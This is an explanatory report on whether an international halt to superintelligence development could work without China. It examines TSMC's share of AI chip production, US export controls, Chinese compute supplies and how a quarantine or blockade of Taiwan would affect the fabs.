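# Taiwan's chip industry and an AI halt that China does not join

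## What a halt without China would rest on

Some AI researchers and advocacy groups want governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until somebody knows how to build it safely. A halt here means an agreement among states to stop training more capable general AI and to stop the research that leads to it. Its supporters mostly fear that developers would lose control of a superintelligence, and some think human extinction is the likely result.

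States do not trust one another to honour an AI halt, so proposals for one usually have inspectors count the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these chips to other firms' designs, and it makes most of them in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. This concentration would mainly make inspections easier if China joined a halt, but if China stayed out, TSMC's factories would become the chief means of limiting its AI development, and they are within easy reach of the Chinese military.

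### The draft treaty and its limits

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI. The paper sets out a full treaty text, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

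The text limits the computing power used to train a model (compute), measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Nobody in a member state may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the text also gives a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. These limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ceiling, and MIRI counts about 30 models that had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Members could keep using their existing models but could not train better ones.

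Members also may not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (AI chips with the combined computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s) together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22. The owner of a hidden cluster just under the limit therefore could not finish a prohibited run in any useful time, but could complete many small runs without reporting them as required.

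MIRI chose to control chips because software is hard to monitor, whereas frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips from a handful of plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20. The treaty notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that prompted MIRI's draft, give a figure of two or three plants for the process used to make most AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex. These arguments are about catching signatories that cheat, however, and a state that never signed has no need to hide its fabs.

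Limits on chips alone would not work for long, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below even the threshold for monitoring. So the draft also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Those restrictions work only on researchers whom a member state can reach.

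### China as a founding member

The draft is structured as a deal between the United States and China that other states join later. The two countries are the first members of its Executive Council, which acts by unanimous consensus. Inspectors from both must approve every monitored training run on site, and each country uses its own intelligence services to check on the other. Very little of this would remain without China. Foreign inspectors could not enter a Chinese data centre, and Beijing would have no good way to verify that American laboratories had stopped.

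Scher and colleagues concede that a halt by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company catches up. The figure is a rough estimate of how far Chinese models trailed in 2025, not a forecast of when China would reach superintelligence. They say nobody knows how much longer that would take. Even a joint American and Chinese halt, they think, would give way to the next competitor within a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

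A separate essay on countries that stay outside looks more encouraging at first. MIRI argues in it that a halt can work without every country, since a coalition that controls chips, fabs and cloud access can deny outsiders the means to build superintelligence. But the argument carries a condition. Outsiders would find it "virtually impossible" to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies. Other parts of the essay lean on Chinese membership too:

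- MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of AI chips join.
- It expects economic pressure to bring most of those countries in, because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.
- It concedes that better algorithms developed outside could one day cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this to take a "compute-poor rogue state" many years.

MIRI's precedents for handling outsiders are North Korea and Iran. China is very different from both, with AI companies that MIRI itself placed only months behind, a large stock of chips, and its own, less advanced chip industry.

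In this scenario, China is the holdout, meaning a state able to build frontier AI that has not joined the halt, and the coalition consists of the United States and its chip-making partners. Without Chinese consent or inspections in China, the coalition has to rely on chip denial, which means keeping advanced chips, fab services and chip-making equipment from the holdout. For the halt to achieve its purpose, chip denial would have to extend the coalition's lead from about six months to many years, even as Chinese researchers improve their algorithms and Chinese engineers improve their fabs. It would also have to survive whatever China did in response, most obviously in Taiwan. Whether chip denial can do this is the central question about a halt without China, and the answer depends first on who makes what, and where.

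### How an AI chip is made

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia leads, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei is the main Chinese designer. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, attributes over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 to Nvidia. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for the specialised software that chip designers use, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of supply-chain bottlenecks.

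A fab turns the design into silicon with machines, and the hardest one to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which produces features smaller than a virus on a wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds it.

The designer then sends the design to TSMC, whose fabs make the processor. Engineers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it in nanometres or by a code. A smaller number means a more advanced process. A separate Epoch AI study of the supply chain lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips under TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, Amazon's Trainium2 under 5 nanometres and AMD's MI350 under 3 nanometres. Most of these fabs are in Taiwan, though TSMC is also building in Arizona.

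A processor also needs very fast memory right beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips, and according to Epoch AI it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC.

TSMC joins processor and memory into one chip through advanced packaging, mainly with its CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) technology. *Artificial Intelligence* puts TSMC's share of the advanced packaging market at roughly 90 per cent. Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. Packaging scores 8,100, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 4,174 and design software 2,030. TVBS News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, describes chip fabrication, packaging and testing as close together on the island, which speeds up production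 but also creates a single point of failure.

The last step is assembly, in which manufacturers mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. The large assemblers, Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn, are Taiwanese, and Business Sweden's *Taiwan's Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm* puts Taiwan's share of AI servers at over 90 per cent. It is safer to read that as Taiwanese companies' share, since they also assemble servers in other countries. Much of the output goes to the United States. Taiwan's exports there rose 78 per cent in 2025, driven by demand for AI, according to The Independent's *Taiwan's AI-powered economy soars in the shadow of bubble fears*.

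Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes an AI chip's processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced wafers (3 to 5 nanometres). Makers of phones, computers and other products used the rest. Packaging and memory therefore limited AI chip production that year, while the wafer fabs could in principle have shifted much more of their output to AI. This makes South Korea, a major HBM producer, nearly as important to chip denial as Taiwan. A coalition that controlled TSMC but let HBM reach China would leave it with access to one of the two scarcest inputs.

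### What 62, 90 and 99 per cent measure

Anyone who reads about Taiwan's chips will meet several incompatible figures for the island's share. They differ mainly because they count different things.

Taiwan had 62 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) in 2024, according to a February 2026 report by Bloomberg Economics. The figure covers all fabs on the island, whoever owns them. Bloomberg estimates that losing access to Taiwan would deprive the world of that share, along with 31 per cent of less advanced logic chips. Taiwan's lead is smaller under a broader definition of "advanced". Counting capacity for all logic chips below 20 nanometres in September 2025, the OECD found 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China (in eight-inch equivalents). That count includes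 processes several generations older than those used for current AI chips, so it understates how much AI depends on the island.

The older version of the 90 per cent figure describes Taiwan's share, and the newer one describes TSMC's. Boston Consulting Group gave Taiwan 92 per cent of the production of logic chips below 10 nanometres, according to Statista. *Artificial Intelligence* still repeated that number in July 2026, with a citation from 2021. It looks out of date. Later work by the same consultancy is among the sources for Bloomberg's 62 per cent, although the two figures may define "advanced" differently. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90 per cent of fabrication at 3 to 5 nanometres, and the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a think tank in Washington, credits the company with more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. TSMC's fabs abroad count towards the company's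 share but not Taiwan's.

Chip denial depends on TSMC's share, because the company can refuse to supply Chinese customers from any of its fabs, while the damage from a war over Taiwan depends on the island's share.

Figures near 99 per cent for TSMC's share refer to AI chips alone. An opinion piece in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering in June 2025 gave TSMC "essentially 100%" of the logic chips in AI data centres, and Epoch AI writes of "nearly all" leading-edge AI chips. This is about right for the chips that American companies buy, but too high for the world as a whole. Epoch AI attributes roughly 6 per cent of the AI chips of 2025 to Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. That would put TSMC's share nearer 94 per cent by number of chips. Huawei's share is small, but it belongs to a company in China,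 the country outside the halt, and control of TSMC would not restrict it.

Bloomberg Economics puts TSMC's share of revenue in the foundry business, which makes all kinds of chips for other firms, at 70 per cent. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, expects 44 per cent for 2026, but of a more broadly defined industry. Neither figure is much use for judging a halt, since both include large quantities of chips for cars, phones and household goods.

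### Taiwan's political position

A coalition that relied on TSMC to contain China would depend on an island that China claims and that the United States, the coalition's leading member, has not promised to defend. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. It says it prefers peaceful unification but has not ruled out force, and President Xi Jinping has called "solving the Taiwan question" a requirement of the national rejuvenation he wants to complete by 2049. Taiwan's 23 million people elect their own government. President Lai Ching-te belongs to the Democratic Progressive Party, while the opposition Kuomintang, which favours more engagement with Beijing, controls the legislature. *Chapter 11* (2025), written for the American Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, cites polls in which 6.4 per cent of Taiwanese supported unification as an eventual goal and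 80.6 per cent opposed Beijing's "One China principle". The United States broke off official relations with Taipei in 1979 to establish them with Beijing. It still sells Taiwan weapons but does not say whether it would fight for the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. President Donald Trump has publicly kept to that policy since he returned to office. As a candidate in 2024, however, he suggested that Taiwan should "pay insurance" for its defence, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites his description of the island as a "negotiating chip".

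## What control of TSMC can deny China

The United States, not Taiwan's government, decides which Chinese companies may buy advanced chips from TSMC, through export rules that it applies to factories in other countries. For now, denying China these chips depends on American law and on TSMC's compliance with it. As of June 2026, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Taiwan was considering its own controls as part of trade talks with the United States, and Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) reported that they would cover every mainland customer.

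### How American rules apply to a fab in Taiwan

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip if its makers used American technology, software or equipment to produce it. The chip need not contain an American part or pass through the United States, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. All advanced fabs use American tools and software, so the rule covers all of TSMC's advanced chips.

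The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls. According to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS began requiring licences in October 2022 for AI chips bound for China that exceeded a certain performance. A year later it also restricted some weaker chips, after learning that they trained models nearly as well.

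Performance limits are hard for a foundry to apply, because the customer designs the chip and another company may finish it. Contracts can stop the foundry from examining the design file. A customer can order a modest-looking die (a single piece of silicon) from one company and have another package it into a product above the limit. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits too. So in January 2025 it required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the designer, or if a suitable fab or packaging company attested that the finished chip had few enough transistors.

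On 19 November 2026 BIS withdrew most of these exceptions for designers with headquarters or a parent company in China. TSMC then halted the affected orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, as long as the chips don't need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC also checks its customers' parent companies, main shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including when orders come through subsidiaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

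Most of this comes from two anonymous people who had seen TSMC's guidance. The company confirmed only that it would comply with the new rules. Another source told the same reporters that some Chinese designers of AI chips could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. If so, TSMC was still supplying part of the industry that the controls were meant to restrict four years after the controls began.

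Denial also has to cover chipmaking equipment, because if China could buy the same machines as TSMC, it would eventually not need TSMC. In October 2023 BIS added machines for making certain chips below 16 nanometres to its export controls, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it extended its claim of jurisdiction to foreign-made equipment if it contains any American chip, and BIS presumes that all such equipment does. The strictest controls apply to certain machines sold to any buyer in China, and broader ones apply to nearly all machines sold to listed Chinese fabs.

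These limits have held back SMIC, China's leading foundry. In its study of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI expects that SMIC won't be able to make chips denser than 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, and it does not expect Chinese-built advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Taiwan contributes almost nothing to these limits, because the restricted machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, which could keep withholding them whatever happened to the island.

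### How Taiwanese chips reach China anyway

Huawei cannot legally order AI processors from TSMC, yet a teardown of the Ascend 910C, its leading AI chip in 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS had by then described in general terms how Chinese buyers place such orders through shell companies and intermediaries and misstate what the chip can do. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, tries to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies and puts the number of 910Cs at about 650,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make another 430,000 in 2026. Each chip contains two dies, so together they would need about 2.2 million. TSMC's share is probably smaller, because Epoch AI attributes only "many" of the 910C's dies to it.

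Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the last of this stockpile in 2026. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665. The dies are probably smaller because SMIC's process produces more defects, which ruin large dies more often than small ones. So the loss of TSMC's dies does appear to be hurting Huawei.

Smuggling is harder for TSMC to prevent, because the company sells the chips to a legitimate customer, usually Nvidia, and someone else diverts the finished servers. ChinaTalk uses an outside estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and puts 2025 at the equivalent of 312,000 H100s. It raised the 2025 estimate from 240,000 after news of a single alleged plot to divert $2.6 billion worth of servers, so the figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with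 a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Prices suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand. By late October 2026 a server with eight Nvidia H200s cost about $900,000 in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

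Chinese companies could also rent the chips they could not buy. BIS had barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China since October 2023, but it had not said that the ban covered renting. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then bought American chips in very large numbers and sold computing time to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents this way, more than they get from any other source, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

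The November 2026 rule directly restricts renting by requiring exporters to obtain a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already provide more have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not yet a ban. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, whoever the customer is, with an exception for American companies.

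Finally, Washington has often allowed sales. Nvidia twice redesigned its products to meet new American limits, and Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s, the last version, before April 2025. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25 per cent tariff, testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number of chips shipped to American customers.

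TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so these licences could have allowed the largest flow of Taiwanese AI chips into China. Beijing prevented this by withholding approval for large imports, although several big internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November 2026. Two anonymous people said that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong that month, but this number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At MIRI's price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, 600,000 chips would be worth almost $19 billion, whereas Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales of this generation to China for the quarter to 25 October. Most of the chips may have been unsold, or the number may be too high. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

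Chinese companies can still legally buy weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, mainly to run models rather than train them. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* cites a source who expected Nvidia to deliver 5 to 10 per cent of the quantities ordered, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three companies.

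A coalition that had halted its own AI development could close most of these leaks more tightly than Washington does now. It would already be counting its members' chips, it would have no commercial reason to license H200 sales to China, and it could cut off Chinese customers' access to data centres on its territory. These measures would not remove the chips already in China.

### How much of China's compute comes from Taiwan

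ChinaTalk estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, counting chips up to roughly the end of 2025. A separate estimate for the newsletter, based on the computing power Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, was nearly the same. Even so, ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

| Source of the compute | H100-equivalents | Maker of the processors |
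|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | TSMC |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | TSMC |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | SMIC, TSMC and others |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | TSMC, almost entirely |

Despite the controls, TSMC made the chips that supplied most of the compute Chinese companies have used so far. Its share is 68 per cent if only imported, smuggled and rented chips are counted, and about 86 per cent if it also made the dies in all the Ascend 910Cs. For chips physically inside China, which a coalition cannot switch off, the range is 50 to 78 per cent. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise these figures a little.

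China's supply of AI chips is shifting towards SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Up to 330,000 of those H100-equivalents are 910Cs, which may contain old TSMC dies, and the remaining 550,000 are Ascend 950s, which depend mainly on SMIC. Imports are harder to estimate. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales amounts to roughly 77,000 H200s, and smugglers would add about 312,000 H100-equivalents if they matched their 2025 volume. On those assumptions, TSMC made between 31 and 57 per cent of the compute that China produces or imports in 2026, depending on how many of the 910Cs contain its dies. The true share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out rented chips and the smaller Chinese designers, some of which were TSMC customers until November.

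The amount that control of TSMC can deny China should fall in 2027. Huawei's stockpile will be gone, Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, and TSMC has halted the Chinese orders. Smuggled chips and the weaker cards that are legal to sell there would then make up most of what Taiwan still supplies to buyers inside China. Tightening the controls on TSMC's Chinese customers further would gain the coalition little, because there would be little left to refuse them.

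### Memory as a separate limit

Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, rather than SMIC's fabs, as the binding limit on Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei stockpiled Samsung's memory before BIS restricted it in December 2024, and smuggled more in 2025. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, had only just begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

Half of Huawei's 2026 output, about 750,000 units, is a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower memory and is better suited to the first stage of answering a user's query than to training. The version with high-bandwidth memory makes up only about 320,000 units, 80,000 of which rely on smuggled supplies. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

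Denying China memory and denying it access to TSMC reinforce each other. Even while memory is scarce, access to TSMC would let Huawei get more computing power from the memory it has. Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, and Epoch AI expects the advantage to reach nine times by 2028. Some of that advantage comes from Nvidia's designs, and some comes from TSMC's denser processes.

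Chinese memory production is growing, too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. After that, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the main constraint, and Huawei's lack of access to TSMC's processes would matter more than it does today.

### Beijing's own proposal to stop using TSMC

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators were considering a ban on the use of overseas foundries. The Ministry of Commerce had asked companies about restrictions that would stop foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and others, according to NDTV's *China May Tighten AI Export Rules To Block Western Buyouts*. China would impose the ban through its list of technologies that companies may not export freely, since sending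 a design to a foreign fab exports the design. By October the proposed regulations covered chip design, large computing clusters, foundation models and AI agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026). The rules on chip design might not restrict which foundry a company uses, though they could.

Such a ban would have hurt Chinese companies in the short run. Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera* points out that it would push their orders onto SMIC and other Chinese fabs that are not ready for them. Some companies warned the ministry that the measures could slow Chinese AI, according to Kommersant's *Китай хочет ужесточить контроль за экспортом ИИ-моделей и чипов*. Since 19 November, however, TSMC has refused most of the same orders, so a Chinese ban would now mostly block orders that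 the Americans have already stopped.

If Chinese law barred Huawei and Alibaba from accepting TSMC's services, as has been proposed, the coalition would lose leverage. It could neither threaten to withdraw those services nor offer to restore them in return for China joining the halt. SMIC would also have guaranteed customers to pay for its expansion. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao takes the proposal as a sign that Beijing already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan's fabs.

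This is plausible, and China's refusal to admit most of the H200s is consistent with it. But the foundry ban would not apply to Nvidia's designs, which account for most of the Taiwanese-made compute China has. Chinese companies also don't seem to share their government's preference, since three of them have just ordered $35 billion worth of Nvidia's weaker cards. The coalition would keep some leverage over these companies as long as Chinese chips were scarce and worse than Nvidia's.

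### What the remaining chips could train

In a halt, the coalition stops training better models however many chips it owns, so the effect of denial depends on how much China can train with the chips it has. Studies of export controls usually compare China's output with Nvidia's, which matters more in a race. Denial looks very effective on that measure. Epoch AI puts Huawei's computing output for 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also arrived at 4 per cent, using assumptions about Huawei's production that it considered very aggressive.

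These figures assume that a training run gets 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| H100s in use | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
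|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |

A thousand H100-equivalents is about 1/1,800 of the compute that ChinaTalk places inside China. One of the internet companies that received 10,000 H200s could pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three days. Huawei could also supply the chips. An Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic power of an H100, so 2,000 of them would match a thousand H100s, and Huawei makes about 4,000 Ascends a day. Poor software might double or triple the number needed, but Huawei could still supply them. Even the new American limit on rented computing is too loose to prevent such a run, since 750 H100s would reach the ceiling in 39 days without the data centre's supplier needing a licence.

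So denying China chips cannot hold it to the halt's threshold. The coalition would have to remove more than 99.9 per cent of the compute already in China, and no policy towards TSMC can remove it.

Denying China access to TSMC has more effect on the largest training runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about 290 days, and that is roughly one in eighteen of the H100-equivalents in China. The government could assemble that many if it made the run a national priority, but the chips belong to many companies, differ in type and are needed to serve existing users, and Nvidia does not service smuggled ones. A run ten times larger would need a million H100s for the same period, which is more than half of China's total, so a shortage of new chips would be a serious obstacle. China would need several years to build up to such runs comfortably without TSMC, but it might need much less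 time if it had free access to TSMC and Korean memory.

Better algorithms reduce the value of that delay. If compute needs keep falling threefold each year, the rate that MIRI cites, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^25 in three years, and 10,000 H100s could train it in 107 days. If compute needs only halved each year, the same chips would need about a year. Huawei produces roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. Algorithmic progress would offset a 25-fold disadvantage in about three years at the faster rate and four and a half at the slower one, while a halt might have to last decades.

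Progress in China might be slower than this during a halt. American companies have far more compute for experiments than Chinese ones, and Chinese researchers learn from what the American companies publish. If the coalition stopped its own research, as the draft treaty requires, Chinese laboratories would have to find more improvements themselves, with fewer chips to test them on. That could turn three years into five or more, though nobody has measured how fast one country's algorithms improve when the leading laboratories elsewhere have stopped.

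## What a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion would do to the fabs

Denying China chips works only as long as TSMC is free to follow American export rules. China could end that freedom with a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion. In a quarantine, the fabs could keep running while Beijing gained a say over who receives their chips. A blockade would probably stop the fabs within about two months for lack of electricity, and an invasion would probably stop them immediately.

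### Quarantine

In a quarantine, Chinese coast guard and customs officers control traffic to Taiwan, and Beijing presents the operation as law enforcement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote two quarantine scenarios after tabletop exercises and expert surveys. In both, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules". In the limited version, cargo ships and tankers must file declarations with Chinese authorities before they enter Taiwan, and China concentrates on one main port. Shipping companies get 48 hours' notice. In the full version, ships need Chinese permission to enter. Chinese officers can board vessels that don't comply, and their owners risk fines or losing access to the Chinese market. China winds the operation down after one to several weeks but keeps more ships around the island than before.

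Neither scenario would necessarily stop a fab. Gas, coal and chemicals would still arrive if shipowners accepted the rules, and engineers would still go to work. Both scenarios cover only ships, and finished processors are light and valuable enough to leave by air. To control the chips, China would have to extend the restrictions to aircraft and outgoing cargo. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Chinese patrols could make planes disclose their cargo or land in China for inspection, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Quarantine* describes inspections of both inbound and outbound shipments.

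TSMC would then still make the chips, but Beijing would decide who received them. Inspectors could pass a shipment for Shenzhen and hold up one for Texas. Scott Swift, a retired American admiral, suggested in a CSIS panel discussion (*Report Launch*, 2025) that China could justify the operation by alleging violations of Chinese laws on making or exporting chips.

China could also demand that TSMC accept Chinese orders again, which would undo chip denial more directly. China could block TSMC's fuel deliveries if it refused, and the United States could cut off its equipment, software and spare parts if it agreed. Nobody knows which threat TSMC would fear more, but losing fuel would probably be the more urgent problem, since a fab can run for some time without new machines but not without electricity.

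Beijing could tighten or relax a quarantine at will. Ending one would be harder for the United States, which would have to use its navy against Chinese officers who claimed to be enforcing customs rules. In a CSIS survey, only 13 per cent of American experts and 9 per cent of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that American forces would intervene. CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard* points out that China could make intervention even less likely by leaving American and Japanese ships alone.

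The cost to China would also be low. The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, expects a quarantine to cause little or no disruption to Chinese trade. In the Bloomberg scenario closest to a quarantine, China gradually expands its control over the waters and airspace around Taiwan. Bloomberg considers this the most likely of its five scenarios and estimates that it would reduce Chinese GDP by 0.6 per cent in the first year. But CSIS thinks China would have to go beyond a quarantine and take overt military action to force Taiwan to surrender.

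China has already practised parts of a quarantine. In June 2026 its coast guard and maritime safety agency sent large ships into the waters east of Taiwan, within 32 nautical miles of the coast. Their crews radioed merchant and fishing vessels to ask about their routes and ports, but did not stop all traffic or use force to turn ships away (Lin, *Quasi-Quarantine Operations Held East of Taiwan*). Taiwan has traditionally regarded these waters as its rear area and a possible route for foreign help. China sent a replacement patrol in early July (Jackson and Blanchard, 2026, *China Launches Coast Guard Patrol East Of Taiwan Despite International Pushback*). By late September, the coast guard was calling the patrols routine (People's Daily, 2026, *China Coast Guard patrols waters east of Taiwan Island*).

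### Blockade

In a blockade, the Chinese military leads the operation and stops sea and air traffic to and from Taiwan. CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* notes that more intense versions could include missile strikes and mines. Unlike a quarantine, a blockade is an act of war under international law, although Beijing could claim it was only exercising authority over its own territory.

TSMC could no longer ship finished chips. It also could not receive high-bandwidth memory from South Korea for its packaging lines, or the specialty chemicals its fabs buy mainly from Japan. The best-studied problem is electricity. Taiwan imports roughly 98 per cent of its energy and generates almost half its electricity from liquefied natural gas and another 30 per cent from coal, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a hawkish American think tank.

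*Lights Out*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes 26 war games that CSIS ran to study a blockade beginning in 2028. At the mildest level, the Chinese coast guard and maritime militia boarded ships, and at the most violent, China attacked American forces and Japan. Taiwan fought alone in some games and with American help in others. In most games the designers fixed how far each side could escalate, but in five the players decided. A typical game ran for 20 turns, each representing one week. In each turn the designers calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected Taiwan's electricity supply and economy.

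They also calculated that if nothing got through, Taiwan would run out of coal in the ninth week and electricity production would fall to 20 per cent of its normal level, enough only for emergency services. By week 26 it would be down to 16 per cent. An energy system with more gas and less coal and nuclear power would reach 20 per cent in week eight. With larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan would still have 80 per cent at that point.

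*A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (Defense News, 2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops when electricity falls to 20 per cent of its normal level. Nine weeks is therefore roughly the longest the fabs could run in a complete blockade unless Taiwan prepared for it. They would probably stop sooner. In an FDD exercise, a blockade could halve electricity production within weeks, according to Fox News. Taiwan's government would then have to choose between supplying chipmakers and supplying hospitals, homes and schools. Even if it favoured the fabs for a while, they might run out of imported chemicals. Taiwan also couldn't ship the chips out, so the government would have little reason to keep the fabs running at the expense of hospitals.

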